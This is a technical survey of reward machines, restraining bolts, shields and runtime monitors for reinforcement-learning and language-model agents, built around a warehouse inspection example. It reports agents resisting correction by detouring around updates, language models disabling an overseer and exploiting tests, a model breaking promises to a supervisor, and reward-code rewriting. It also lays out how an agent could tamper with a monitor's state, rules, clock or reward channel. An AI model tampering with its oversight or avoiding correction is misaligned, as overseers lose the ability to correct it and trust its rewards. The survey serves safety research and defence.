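More recent work has moved to larger problems. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained neural networks under a modified bolt to play Pac-Man in a maze with two ghosts and 55 food pellets. Their agents learned to follow rules with deadlines and rules that conflicted with each other. In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption that the bolt reads its propositions without error.

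### What the bolt does not guarantee

De Giacomo and colleagues expect that, with enough training, the agent's policy will generally satisfy the bolt's formulas, but they don't guarantee this during or after training. While it learns, the agent has to try actions that break a rule to find out that they bring less reward. After training, it may still break a rule that is impossible to follow, since the bolt's designer can write any formula over any features. It may also break a rule it could follow if its own task gives more reward than the bolt does.

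Formally checking whether a trained policy satisfies the bolt's formula would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's propositions. The construction is convenient mainly because the designer doesn't have to build this model and can let the world or a simulator link the agent's features to the bolt's. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to build the model anyway.

Later versions of the restraining bolt offer stronger guarantees for optimal policies. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalize violations instead of rewarding compliance, because a bolt that rewards compliance can also reward the agent for prolonging an episode in which nothing has triggered the rule. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, the same researchers then rank the rules by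 importance and compute penalties large enough that every optimal policy minimizes violations of the most important rule first, then the next, and so on.

In one test, a simulated merchant had to reach a market before sunset and, less importantly, avoid dangerous areas. Under the computed penalties, it crossed one dangerous area to reach the market in time and avoided another that would have led to more goods. The method guarantees the lowest expected number of violations, with later ones discounted, but that minimum can still be above zero, as it was here. Computing the penalties for this small map took about two and a half hours. This version also replaces the separate sensors with one labelling function, shared by the bolt and the agent's environment, which determines the propositions from the agent's own state and action. That satisfies the assumption missing from the original proof,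 but the bolt can no longer enforce a rule about something outside the agent's state, such as a guest's age.

### Reading the rules and changing them

Read access does not let the agent edit the specification, but it affects how fast the agent learns and how easily it finds flaws in the rule.

Showing the learner the whole machine makes counterfactual updates possible, but these spread the effects of bad rules as quickly as those of good ones. The simpler warehouse formula, for example, accepts an inspection and a shipment in the same step. Suppose the agent has already had a parcel inspected, and a step then produces the report {inspected, shipped}. The machine correctly gives a reward of 1. The counterfactual update for "not inspected" also gives 1, so the agent learns about the loophole without using it. A person reading the table might find the flaw just as easily and fix it, which is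 a reason for designers to show auditors the rules whether or not they show them to the learner.

Hiding both the rules and the machine state makes the task harder to learn. The agent on the loading dock couldn't observe whether the inspection had registered, so it would have to rely on its own record of where it had been. Hidden rules also may not stay secret. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that reconstructs a reward machine from traces containing errors. A restraining bolt withholds those traces, so its learner has less information. But the learner still finds out which actions, in which places, bring rewards, and secrecy becomes less useful as it learns more.

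Sending only the machine state is a compromise. The agent can tell how far it has got, and the designer can attach the same bolt to different agents or give one agent a new bolt. The agent loses the counterfactual updates, although the monitor could compute them and send them with the real reward. That would reveal part of the table at every step, and it could also teach the agent something false. Suppose the dock door unlocks only for inspected parcels, and the agent's features don't include the lock. If the agent pushes the door with an uninspected parcel and finds it locked, the counterfactual update for "inspected" would wrongly record that the door stays locked after an inspection too.

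Hiding the rules does not prevent editing either. An agent that knows nothing about them may still stumble on a command that overwrites its reward with 1, and whether it learns to repeat the command depends on how it is trained.

### The parts that have to be out of reach

In the pseudocode by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a single loop chooses the action, calls the labelling function, advances the machine, computes the reward and updates the agent's estimates. The same code could run in two processes without changing the mathematics, with the labelling, machine and reward in one and the choices and estimates in the other. But the specification is external only if the learner cannot write to any of the following parts.

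| Part | Its job in the warehouse | What write access would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Hold the table of transitions and rewards | Sending "shipped" from "not inspected" to "done" |
| Stored machine state | Records whether the inspection has happened | Setting "inspected" without an inspection |
| Clock | Decides when the monitor takes a reading | Shipping a parcel between readings |
| Reset | Returns the machine to "not inspected" for a new episode | Escaping from "failed", or clearing an unfinished duty |
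| Reward channel | Carries the reward to the learning algorithm | Changing a 0 to a 1 on the way |
| Detector code | Turns camera and scanner signals into propositions | Reporting "inspected" for every image |

The monitor computes the reward from its own stored copy of the machine state. If the agent overwrites the copy it was sent, it may choose worse actions, but the monitor's copy is unaffected. The theorem on restraining bolts assumes that the environment advances the automaton correctly, and therefore that the monitor's copy is safe.

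The clock is easy to overlook because the usual definitions leave it out. The original bolt assumes that the agent's features and the bolt's readings arrive at the same moments. De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi add a clock that selects which steps reach the monitor, such as every second step or every step at which some proposition is true. If the warehouse monitor took readings only when the dock light was on, an agent that could reach the switch could turn the light off and ship parcels unrecorded. It could do this without access to the monitor's memory, so the designer has to protect whatever drives the clock as well as the clock's code.

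Resets cause a similar difficulty. In the 2018 experiments, a separate program ended each episode when the agent satisfied the formula, made it impossible to satisfy or reached its action limit. The modified bolts also reset within an episode. After a violation, Neufeld and colleagues return the automaton to its initial state for some rules and to its previous state for others, so that the monitor can detect the next violation. Suppose a parcel has arrived and the agent must have it inspected before closing time. If the agent could trigger a return to the initial state, the monitor would lose its record that an inspection was due. The proposition "Done" needs the same protection when the timing of a formula's reward depends on it.

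The reward channel extends all the way to the learning algorithm. A monitor might correctly send a 0 to a training program that adds up the wrong numbers, or to a log file that the agent can edit before the training program reads it. In either case, the agent would learn from a different reward even though the rules were intact. The monitor's copy of the factor that weights its reward against the agent's own should also be out of the agent's reach, since setting that factor to zero would remove the influence of the monitor's reward without changing any rules.

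The experiments on restraining bolts did not test any of these protections. De Giacomo and colleagues separated the bolt from the agent so that designers could build and reuse them independently. The agent's actions in their tasks, such as moving a paddle or delivering a snack, gave it no way to reach the bolt's files. An agent that can run commands on the same computer as its monitor might be able to reach the monitor's files.

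## Whether a learner gains by editing the specification

Suppose the warehouse agent can run commands on the computer that hosts its monitor, and one of those commands overwrites the stored machine state. Whether the agent runs that command depends on how it chooses its actions. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that simply maximizes future reward may well have a reason to make such an edit, and they describe other agents that would have no reason to, even with full access.

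### When an edit pays

Here, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. A causal influence diagram helps identify such events. It is a graph of the decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's actions and rewards. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows leads from an action, through that thing, to a reward.

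In an ordinary decision process, action A₁ affects the next state S₂, which determines the reward R₂. Everitt and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Its parameters at step t are Θₜ, and the reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). A₁ can now affect R₂ through the state of the world, which is what the designer cares about (A₁ → S₂ → R₂), or through the parameters (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂). The learner can gain by editing the parameters only if the second path exists, but the path doesn't guarantee a gain. If the function already gave the highest possible reward in every state, for example, no edit could raise it.

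In one gridworld, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two parameters, each either −1 or +1, set the reward per rock and per diamond. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks instead. Stepping on a parameter's tile flips its sign, and stepping on a tile that represents the user sets both parameters to the intended values. A standard optimal agent sets both to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. Legitimate updates also change the parameters, so this counts as tampering only because the designer assumed that the agent would stay off the parameter tiles and wouldn't walk around the user.

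The simplest edit in the warehouse would fix the reward output at 1. At γ = 0.9, the agent would then collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, for a total of 10, without shipping anything. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves a more general result. If some action always brings the maximum reward of 1, and honest actions bring at most r < 1 on average, then the optimal policy takes that action in every state. Doing one step of honest work first would reduce the agent's expected return by at least 1 − r.

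### Scoring plans by the present rule

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. They call it current-reward-function optimization. At each step k, the agent does the following:

1. It uses a model of the world to simulate the states that each possible plan would lead to.
2. It scores all those states with the reward function in force now, Θₖ, even if the plan would change the function along the way.
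3. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever function is in force at step k + 1.

The agent therefore maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Replacing the reward function later does not raise the agent's score under the current function, which is already fixed when the agent acts.

A reward machine complicates this, because its reward depends on the stored machine state as well as the rules. Suppose the inspection bench is again the distant one, so the honest route returns about 0.31. Writing "inspected" into the monitor's memory takes one step, and carrying the parcel to the dock takes two more. The monitor then reads { }, { }, {shipped} and gives a reward of 1, for a return of 0.81. Editing the rules so that "shipped" leads from "not inspected" to "done" would take just as long. How strongly the agent favors these plans depends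 on how it scores them.

| How the agent scores a plan | Inspect, then ship | Overwrite the machine state, then ship | Edit the rules, then ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward it expects to receive | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Present rules, applied to the monitor's stored state | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Present rules, run from the present state over the predicted reports | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that scores plans in the second way gains nothing by changing the rules, but it treats the state stored in the monitor's memory as part of the world, so it can still gain by overwriting that state. To remove that incentive, the agent has to run its own copy of the machine on the reports it expects. The copy starts in "not inspected", reads { }, { }, {shipped} and ends in "failed", regardless of what the monitor's memory contains by then.

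Everitt and colleagues also argue that a rule based on the whole history of an episode can't deter editing by itself, because it can't penalize the agent after another rule has replaced it, but that designers can combine it with current-reward-function optimization. A reward machine is such a rule, and it condenses the history into one machine state. Running a copy does not help with the photograph, though, because the agent correctly predicts that the camera will report an inspection, so that plan would still score 0.73.

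### Accepting a correction

An agent that scores plans by its current rule can reverse its own actions when the rule changes. In the gridworld, it might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering (TI stands for time-inconsistency) if it takes such reversals into account when planning, and TI-ignoring if it plans as if it would follow the current rule for the rest of the episode.

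The difference matters when the designer wants to correct a mistake. Suppose the monitor's first rule gives a reward of 1 for any shipment, inspected or not. The designer has set up an update at the packing desk that will install the correct rule. The direct route to the dock passes the desk and takes two steps, for a return of 0.9. A detour around the desk takes three steps, for a return of 0.81.

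A TI-considering agent predicts that, after the update, it will go to the distant bench before shipping. That late shipment is worth only 0.31 under its present rule, so it takes the detour and avoids the correction. A TI-ignoring agent scores the direct route at 0.9, as if the update would not change its later behaviour. It walks past the desk, receives the new rule and then plans by it. The gridworld agents behave the same way. The TI-considering agent gathers rocks, avoiding both the user and the parameter tiles, while the TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

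Which kind of agent is better depends on whether the designer is more worried about accidental changes to the agent's rule or about being unable to change it themselves. A TI-considering agent resists both kinds of change. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the learning algorithm can influence which kind of agent results. Some variants of Sarsa, the algorithm used in the restraining bolt experiments, may naturally take future changes to the rule into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

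Both claims assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the dock door opened whenever the monitor's stored state was "inspected", the agent might overwrite the state to get through the door. Both claims also assume that the score for a future state does not depend on which rule will be in force then. For TI-considering agents, the rules must also carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might edit them to learn from the designer's reaction.

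A TI-ignoring agent does not seek corrections either, and would never visit the desk if it were off the agent's route. Everitt and colleagues describe another design, direct learning, in which the agent treats the designer's updates as evidence about an intended reward function that it cannot alter. In the gridworld, such an agent goes straight to the user if it knows that the updates are trustworthy. But the designer has to specify how updates relate to intentions, and if this specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent might also seek information in harmful ways, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

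Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with an agent that does foresee the effects of an update, and changes the agent's goal so that it accepts the update anyway. Hudson first gives the agent an option to refuse any update without penalty. In the warehouse, the direct route with refusal is then worth 0.9, so the agent no longer gains by taking the detour, which is worth 0.81. The new goal rewards each action with what it would have been worth with refusal, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts updates. The direct route with acceptance is now worth 0.9 + δ, more than refusing or taking the detour.

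The agent receives this reward when it selects an action, before carrying it out, and ignores any it would receive later. Editing the specification therefore cannot raise the reward for choosing to edit, which the agent has already received. But this reward is a prediction of future reward, and in Hudson's training scheme the prediction comes from a second output of the agent's own neural network. The source of the reward is then inside the learner, although an external specification was meant to keep it outside.

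Hudson trained agents in a gridworld with two tiles that could shut them down, only one of which the designer had approved as a shutdown channel. The agents were meant to disable only the unapproved tile. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents with ordinary rewards, bonuses for updates or hard-coded acceptance almost never did. In a second test, three language models wrote code for tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They were told that another model would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the models could disable this overseer, they did so 73% of the time with the plain goal of passing the tests and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. They exploited the tests about 90% of the time with either goal. The language models received the goal only in a prompt, so the result is weak evidence of what training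 on it would do.

### Removing the means or the motive

Isolation prevents the agent's actions from affecting the specification. Current-reward-function optimization still allows the agent's actions to affect the specification, but prevents a future specification from affecting the agent's score.

Isolation works whatever the agent's goal is, and it also prevents accidental overwriting. It depends on the designer having found every route to the monitor, and some routes don't look like write access. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of ordinary moves. If the agent finds such a route, isolation gives it no reason to avoid using it. The designer's own channel for updates is another route, and closing it would make mistakes in the rule permanent.

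Objective design can still work after an agent finds a way to edit its specification, because an agent that scores plans by its current reward function gains nothing from the edit itself. Greater skill at planning doesn't change that. But the method assumes that the agent chooses its actions by this score and that the conditions on the reward function hold. It also gives a TI-ignoring agent no reason to preserve the specification. If wiping the monitor's disk would free up space for a faster route planner, losing the specification stored there would not lower the agent's score.

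The two protections fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to use both. Isolation is easier to check, because a designer can inspect file permissions but has no equally dependable way to find out what a trained neural network is maximizing.

### Whether trained policies pursue reward

An optimal agent would choose the plan that returns 0.81 over the one that returns 0.31, but training may not produce an optimal agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training generally won't produce an agent that pursues reward for its own sake. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

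The argument depends on how a policy-gradient algorithm, the kind the essay addresses, uses reward. The algorithm lets the agent act and then makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely in similar situations, so it can't strengthen an action the agent has never taken. If an untrained warehouse policy would randomly issue the overwriting command once in a million episodes, the chance of it doing so even once in 10,000 episodes is about 1%. If it did, though, the simplest version of the algorithm would reinforce the command about 2.6 times as strongly as an honest delivery, because it reinforces actions in proportion to their returns.

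Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, such as the one for counterfactual updates, usually assume that the agent keeps trying every action, so it would eventually try the command. Turner replies that no real agent explores like this, since one that tried everything would soon destroy itself. To prevent an agent from pressing its reward button by accident early in training, he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. By then, an agent trained to put rubbish in a bin should foresee that pressing the button would make it stop caring about rubbish, and so avoid the button.

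This advice relies on isolation when the agent is most likely to try things at random. The later reason for leaving the button alone also resembles the reasoning of a TI-considering agent, which resists correction. The essay quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped it, as saying that the AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values.

In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that training does favour reward-seeking. If a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, and gradient descent will select that policy over time. He thinks incomplete exploration prevents this only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, defends the weaker claim that an agent won't necessarily pursue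 reward. If reward and completion coincide in its early experience, it may come to value either one. An agent that values completion could then avoid situations in which the two differ, so training would never correct it.

Lukas Finnveden finds this plausible when the only way to separate reward from the task is to seize control of the reward. It seems less likely to him when reward and the task differ in small ways everywhere, because an agent that reasons about what earns reward can then almost always do slightly better. Flaws in a reward machine create such differences. If the warehouse rule rewards shipping the same parcel repeatedly, an agent may learn to look for whatever the monitor rewards, and editing the monitor is another way to get reward.

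Training experiments give some support to each side. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on their text gridworlds and found that the models settled on strategies that earned reward early, before discovering safer ones. Prompts to explore and a bonus for varied actions did not fix this. The finding concerns gaming, but it fits the view that training reinforces what the agent happens to try. Such reinforcement does not always favour honest behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), trained agents relieved their simulated internal needs and left the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. Giving honest behaviour the highest reward may therefore not be enough to make an agent learn it.

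Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether beliefs about reward affect what a trained model does. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned copies on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

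This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model act on its beliefs about the grader. It does not show whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. The task also did not involve editing the grader, although language models in Anthropic's 2024 experiment occasionally rewrote their reward code. Language models also differ from the agents Turner mainly considered, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay mentions pretraining as a complication but does not analyse it.

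Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason why varied training might favour reward-seeking. A goal that applies in every task gets reinforced in every task, whereas a habit specific to one task does not. But training could equally favour related goals that lead to different behaviour once an edit is possible. For example, a model that seeks the number used to train it would overwrite that number if it found a bug that allowed this, whereas a model that seeks to remain in use might leave the bug alone if exploiting it could lead developers to replace the model. Redwood Research proposes giving a model genuine control of its own training inside a sealed container, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. However, the model might behave well because it doesn't believe the offer.

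### Agents that plan

The argument from exploration is much weaker for an agent that plans with a model of the world. If its model covers the monitor's computer, such an agent can work out that overwriting "not inspected" leads to a return of 0.81 without ever having tried it. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximizing expected reward, would seize its reward channel, but doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI. In the comments on the essay, Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to foresee how rewards will change it can already predict well enough to pursue the rewards themselves.

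Whether a planner gains by editing the specification depends largely on how it scores plans. If it uses a reward predictor learned from honest episodes, the predictor could have learned to track either "the parcel was inspected and shipped" or "the monitor issued a 1", because the two always occurred together. Its score for an edit is therefore an extrapolation, and the designer can't tell from those episodes whether that score will be high or low.

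If the planner instead scores plans by the present rule, the designer avoids this uncertainty, but the planner needs access to the rule. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this method, called current-reward-function optimization, is easiest when the agent knows the reward function. A designer who hides the rules from the agent, as in a restraining bolt, therefore gives up the simplest way to remove the agent's motive to edit them.

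## Scoring violations or blocking them

A reward machine responds to a violation only after it has happened. If the agent ships an uninspected parcel, the machine moves to "failed" and gives no reward, but the parcel is already on the lorry. A shield can use the same rules to stop the shipment. It controls the lock on the dock door and keeps the door locked if the agent tries to ship a parcel while the machine state is "not inspected".

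A reward influences behaviour only through what the agent learns or plans, so agents under the restraining bolt could break its rules both during training and afterwards. A shield works from the first step of training, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. The designer has to protect a shield's rules and stored state from editing as carefully as a reward machine's. The shield also needs control over the agent's actions, while a reward machine only needs to observe what happens.

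### Building a shield

A shield sometimes has to act before the step that would break the rule. Suppose parcels travel to the lorry on a conveyor belt that takes two steps and that nobody can stop. Once an uninspected parcel is on the belt, the violation is certain, so the shield has to stop the agent from putting it there. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how a program can find the points after which a violation can no longer be prevented.

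The designer supplies two automata, a specification and an abstraction. The specification automaton tracks the rule and marks some states, such as "failed", as unsafe. The abstraction is a coarse model of the environment. It can leave out most details, but it must allow every sequence of events the real environment could produce. For the belt, it only needs to include that a loaded parcel moves one place at each step.

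A program combines the specification and the abstraction into a safety game, in which each state g pairs a specification state with an abstraction state. In each round, the environment picks any label l that the abstraction allows, the agent picks an action a, and the game moves to δ(g, l, a). The agent loses if it reaches an unsafe specification state. The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can avoid unsafe states forever, whichever allowed labels the environment picks.

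The program can find W by elimination. It starts with all the safe states and deletes any state where some label would leave the agent with no action leading to a remaining state. It repeats this until nothing changes. In the warehouse, "uninspected, at the end of the belt" goes first, because every action there leads to a shipment. "Uninspected, at the start of the belt" goes next. "Uninspected, on the shelf" survives, because the agent can leave the parcel where it is. At each step, the shield then allows these actions:

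λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

For an uninspected parcel on the shelf, this set includes waiting and carrying the parcel to the bench, but not loading the belt.

Alshiekh and colleagues also give a larger example, a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, possibly with none flowing out. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve could close.

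If the real environment stays within the abstraction, the labels are correct, and the starting state is in W, the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and no sequence of allowed actions breaks the rule. This guarantee holds for any learning algorithm. The shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then make a violation unavoidable. A cruder abstraction is easier to write but makes the shield block more actions.

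The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or let it choose freely and replace any action that isn't on the list. Replacement works even on a finished policy that has no information about the shield, but during training the designer has to decide how to reward the agent's original choice. A penalty discourages that choice, though the final policy may still make it sometimes. If the agent gets whatever reward the replacement earned, it has no reason to learn to tell the two actions apart. A warehouse agent trained this way might head for the dock with every parcel and rely on the lock to stop it. With either reward scheme, the shield has to stay in place after training.

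In the 2018 experiments, a simulated car trained without a shield still hit walls at the end of training, while a shielded car never hit one. In a small grid world, large penalties for unsafe moves left an unshielded agent with less reward than a shielded one. These environments were simple enough for the researchers to write an abstract model of the environment by hand. Systems built in 2026 for language models often have no model of the environment and check each action only against the events so far.

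### Rules that blocking can and cannot enforce

A shield can enforce a rule only if every violation involves a step that the shield could have blocked. This limits shields to safety properties, which are rules whose violations always occur within a finite number of steps and can't be undone by later ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) traces this limit to earlier work on security automata, which describe what one program can enforce by monitoring another as it runs.

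The warehouse rule is only partly of this kind, because "until" requires the inspection as well as banning earlier shipping. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses "weak until" (W) for ordering rules, which keeps only the ban. A shield can enforce the formula ¬shipped W (inspected ∧ ¬shipped), which forbids shipping until an inspection has happened, and forever if none does. The rest of the rule, F shipped, requires shipping to happen eventually. This is harder to enforce because an agent can wait forever without any single step breaking the rule.

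A deadline makes the requirement enforceable in principle. If the parcel has to ship within 20 steps, the shield can compute the latest step at which the agent can set off in time and replace any other action the agent chooses at that step. But if the abstraction allows the dock door to jam for 20 steps, no strategy is certain to succeed, so the program can't build a shield.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of deadline. In its monitor, "a → F b" means that b must happen before a happens again. So "arrived → F inspected" fails if a second parcel arrives before the first is inspected. The monitor can detect that failure, but it can prevent it only if it also controls the loading bay door, and the last parcel of the day has no deadline.

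*MENTOR* is a shield that stops a language-model agent from finishing while a duty is open. It turns the rules into a game like the one above, then marks each possible action as unsafe, as progress towards an open duty, or as neither. In one example, an agent booking a trip has to check the distance first and can't end the task until a booking has been confirmed. When the shield blocks an action, it also suggests a permitted one that would help. Anand and colleagues found that without this advice an agent may keep repeating the blocked action. In tests covering eight domains, small open-weight models with the shield followed the rules more often than proprietary models without it. But stopping an agent from finishing does not make it do the work, and it may run out of time before the duty is met.

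### Intercepting a tool call

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, structured requests such as "ship parcel H123" that a separate program carries out. A monitor can intercept each call before it runs. In the usual cycle, which Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, the monitor predicts the resulting state and checks it against the rules. It then either runs the call or discards the predicted state and sends the agent an explanation. *Kairos* (2026) notes that the monitor has to report a refusal, because the agent might otherwise carry on as if the action had taken effect.

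*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind for the written instructions that come with agents' tools. It converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, an output and a success or error status. A language model translates the instructions into rules over finite traces, which are sequences of these events. A solver, which tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks the trace against the rules. *VIGIL* blocks a call immediately if a precondition fails, and checks for unfulfilled duties when the run ends.

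The warehouse precondition would require a successful "inspect" event with parcel number x before any "ship" event with the same x. The shared x, like a shared barcode, ties both events to the same parcel. A single step can't satisfy both parts of the rule, because the inspection must come strictly earlier.

Li and colleagues tested *VIGIL* on 152 recorded runs by language-model agents, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two monitors that judge one pending call at a time, and with a language model that read the whole trace.

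| Monitor | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| *VIGIL* | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The advantage was specific to rules about order and matching values. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually revealed the violation, *VIGIL* was only slightly ahead of the next best system. Removing its ability to connect rules to argument values reduced the share of violations it caught from 96% to 64%.

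The false-alarm rate matters more in ordinary use, where violations are probably rarer than in this test. If one run in 100 broke a rule, 10,000 runs at the same error rates would produce about 96 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Some false alarms came from errors in translating instructions into rules. In one case, the instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translated rule omitted "bulk". The solver applied that rule correctly, so *VIGIL* flagged a change to a single event.

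Li and colleagues also tested *VIGIL* on 216 runs with published tools, replacing outside commands with harmless substitutes. It raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 as real violations. In one run, the instructions required the agent to stop if a command-line program was out of date. The version check failed, but the agent continued. *VIGIL* did not intervene in live work in either study, so these results show how well it detects violations but not how agents respond to being blocked.

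Blocking an agent's actions can help it finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short Python checks on tool arguments and database records to block actions. This improved both safety and task success, because the blocked actions would have corrupted the records without any visible error.

Designers can also check some agents before running them. *Agentproof* extracts the graph of possible steps from agents built in four common frameworks, pairs each step with a state of the rule's automaton, and searches every path for a violation. Xavier and colleagues applied 15 rules to 18 workflows. For the rule types they compared, the search found the violations that 180 random runs had exposed, plus a missing human review on a path that those runs never took. Separate checks found that 5 workflows had structural faults, such as dead ends, and 10 had no human approval step. The researchers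 wrote the workflows themselves and included faults deliberately, so these counts don't show how common such faults are. Checking the structure of a graph with 5,000 steps took about a tenth of a second.

This method needs a workflow with a fixed graph, and a rule can still allow steps in the wrong order. *Agentproof*'s rule for approving software deployments is "deploy → F approve", which accepts an approval given after the deployment. To require approval before deployment, a designer needs a precondition like the one for shipping.

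### Uncertain labels and incomplete traces

The monitors above treat each label as true or false, but a classifier often provides only a probability. Rounding each probability separately can hide a risk that builds up over several steps. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead calculate the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with all the estimates, and block the action if that probability reaches a set limit.

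In one example, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and sends the result to another company. The estimated probability of sensitive content is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events were independent, the probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. But the tool might fail only when A contains sensitive data, which would raise A's contribution from 0.09 to 0.1. If, in addition, B is sensitive only when A's redaction succeeds, there is no overlap to subtract and the total is 0.3. With a limit of 0.3, the monitor would block the message under this worst-case estimate but allow it under the estimate that assumes independence.

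The exact calculation must consider every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never underestimates the worst case. On a benchmark of shell-command tasks with a limit of 0.5, it blocked every run whose exact worst case exceeded the limit and no others. A sampling method that assumed independence blocked only 70% of those runs, as did a monitor that rounded each probability first. The approximation took 0.22 seconds on average.

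The researchers generated the probabilities at random and defined a run as unsafe if its worst case exceeded the limit. The experiment therefore tests the calculation but can't show how many real leaks the monitor would prevent. In long runs, the worst case can approach 1 even if each probability is small, and the monitor would then block almost everything. The method also assumes that an attacker can't affect how often the tools fail.

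A monitor can also fail because it receives the wrong part of the trace. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) combined two monitors for an agent that repairs computer systems and sends reports. The temporal monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before any repair, and refused reports labelled as secret. The report monitor checked each report's destination and searched its text for a secret key. Ferrando ran scripted sequences containing 6 unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. With no monitor, all 6 unsafe requests went through. Each monitor alone let 2 through, and both together let none through. No safe request was blocked. One of the temporal monitor's misses was a secret report labelled as harmless, which the report monitor caught by reading the text.

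In a second test, Ferrando kept both monitors active and changed only what the temporal monitor received. That monitor had to check that each report had an approval for the same incident. The test included six unsafe report requests and two safe ones.

| Events given to the temporal monitor | Unsafe reports sent, of 6 | Safe reports blocked, of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and report requests, with incident numbers | 0 | 0 |
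| The same events without incident numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Report requests only | 0 | 2 |

Without incident numbers, the monitor let through a report on one incident because another had been approved. The warehouse has the same problem if the rule requires matching barcodes but the camera outputs only "inspected". Without the approval events, the monitor had no basis for allowing any report. The sequences were few and scripted, so the results illustrate how each failure works, not how often it would occur.

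Ferrando also states that, in general, a monitor's view of events is sufficient only if any two histories that look the same in that view should receive the same verdict. The real inspection and the photograph produce the same trace, so no monitor that receives only that trace can enforce a rule about real inspections.

### Requests to the monitor and facts about the world

Ferrando proves that blocking prevents every violation of a safety rule under four conditions. Every action with an effect must pass through the monitor (complete mediation). The monitor must handle actions one at a time, so that its record is up to date when it decides. It must reject every action that would break the rule, and a rejection or a malfunction must stop the action. The history then still obeys the rule after each completed action.

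Complete mediation depends on where the monitor is placed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* places its checks at the agent's tool calls. *Kairos* places its own at the input and output layer of the host computer, because a monitor at the tool-call level receives only the actions that the agent declares. In the warehouse, complete mediation means that the dock door is the only way out and only the monitor can unlock it.

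The monitor must also distinguish a request from its effect. If it recorded a refused request as "shipped", the machine would move to "failed" and the monitor would refuse all later requests, even after a proper inspection. The warehouse therefore needs a separate proposition, "ship requested". A refused request then leaves the machine in "not inspected", and a log can still record the attempt for the designer.

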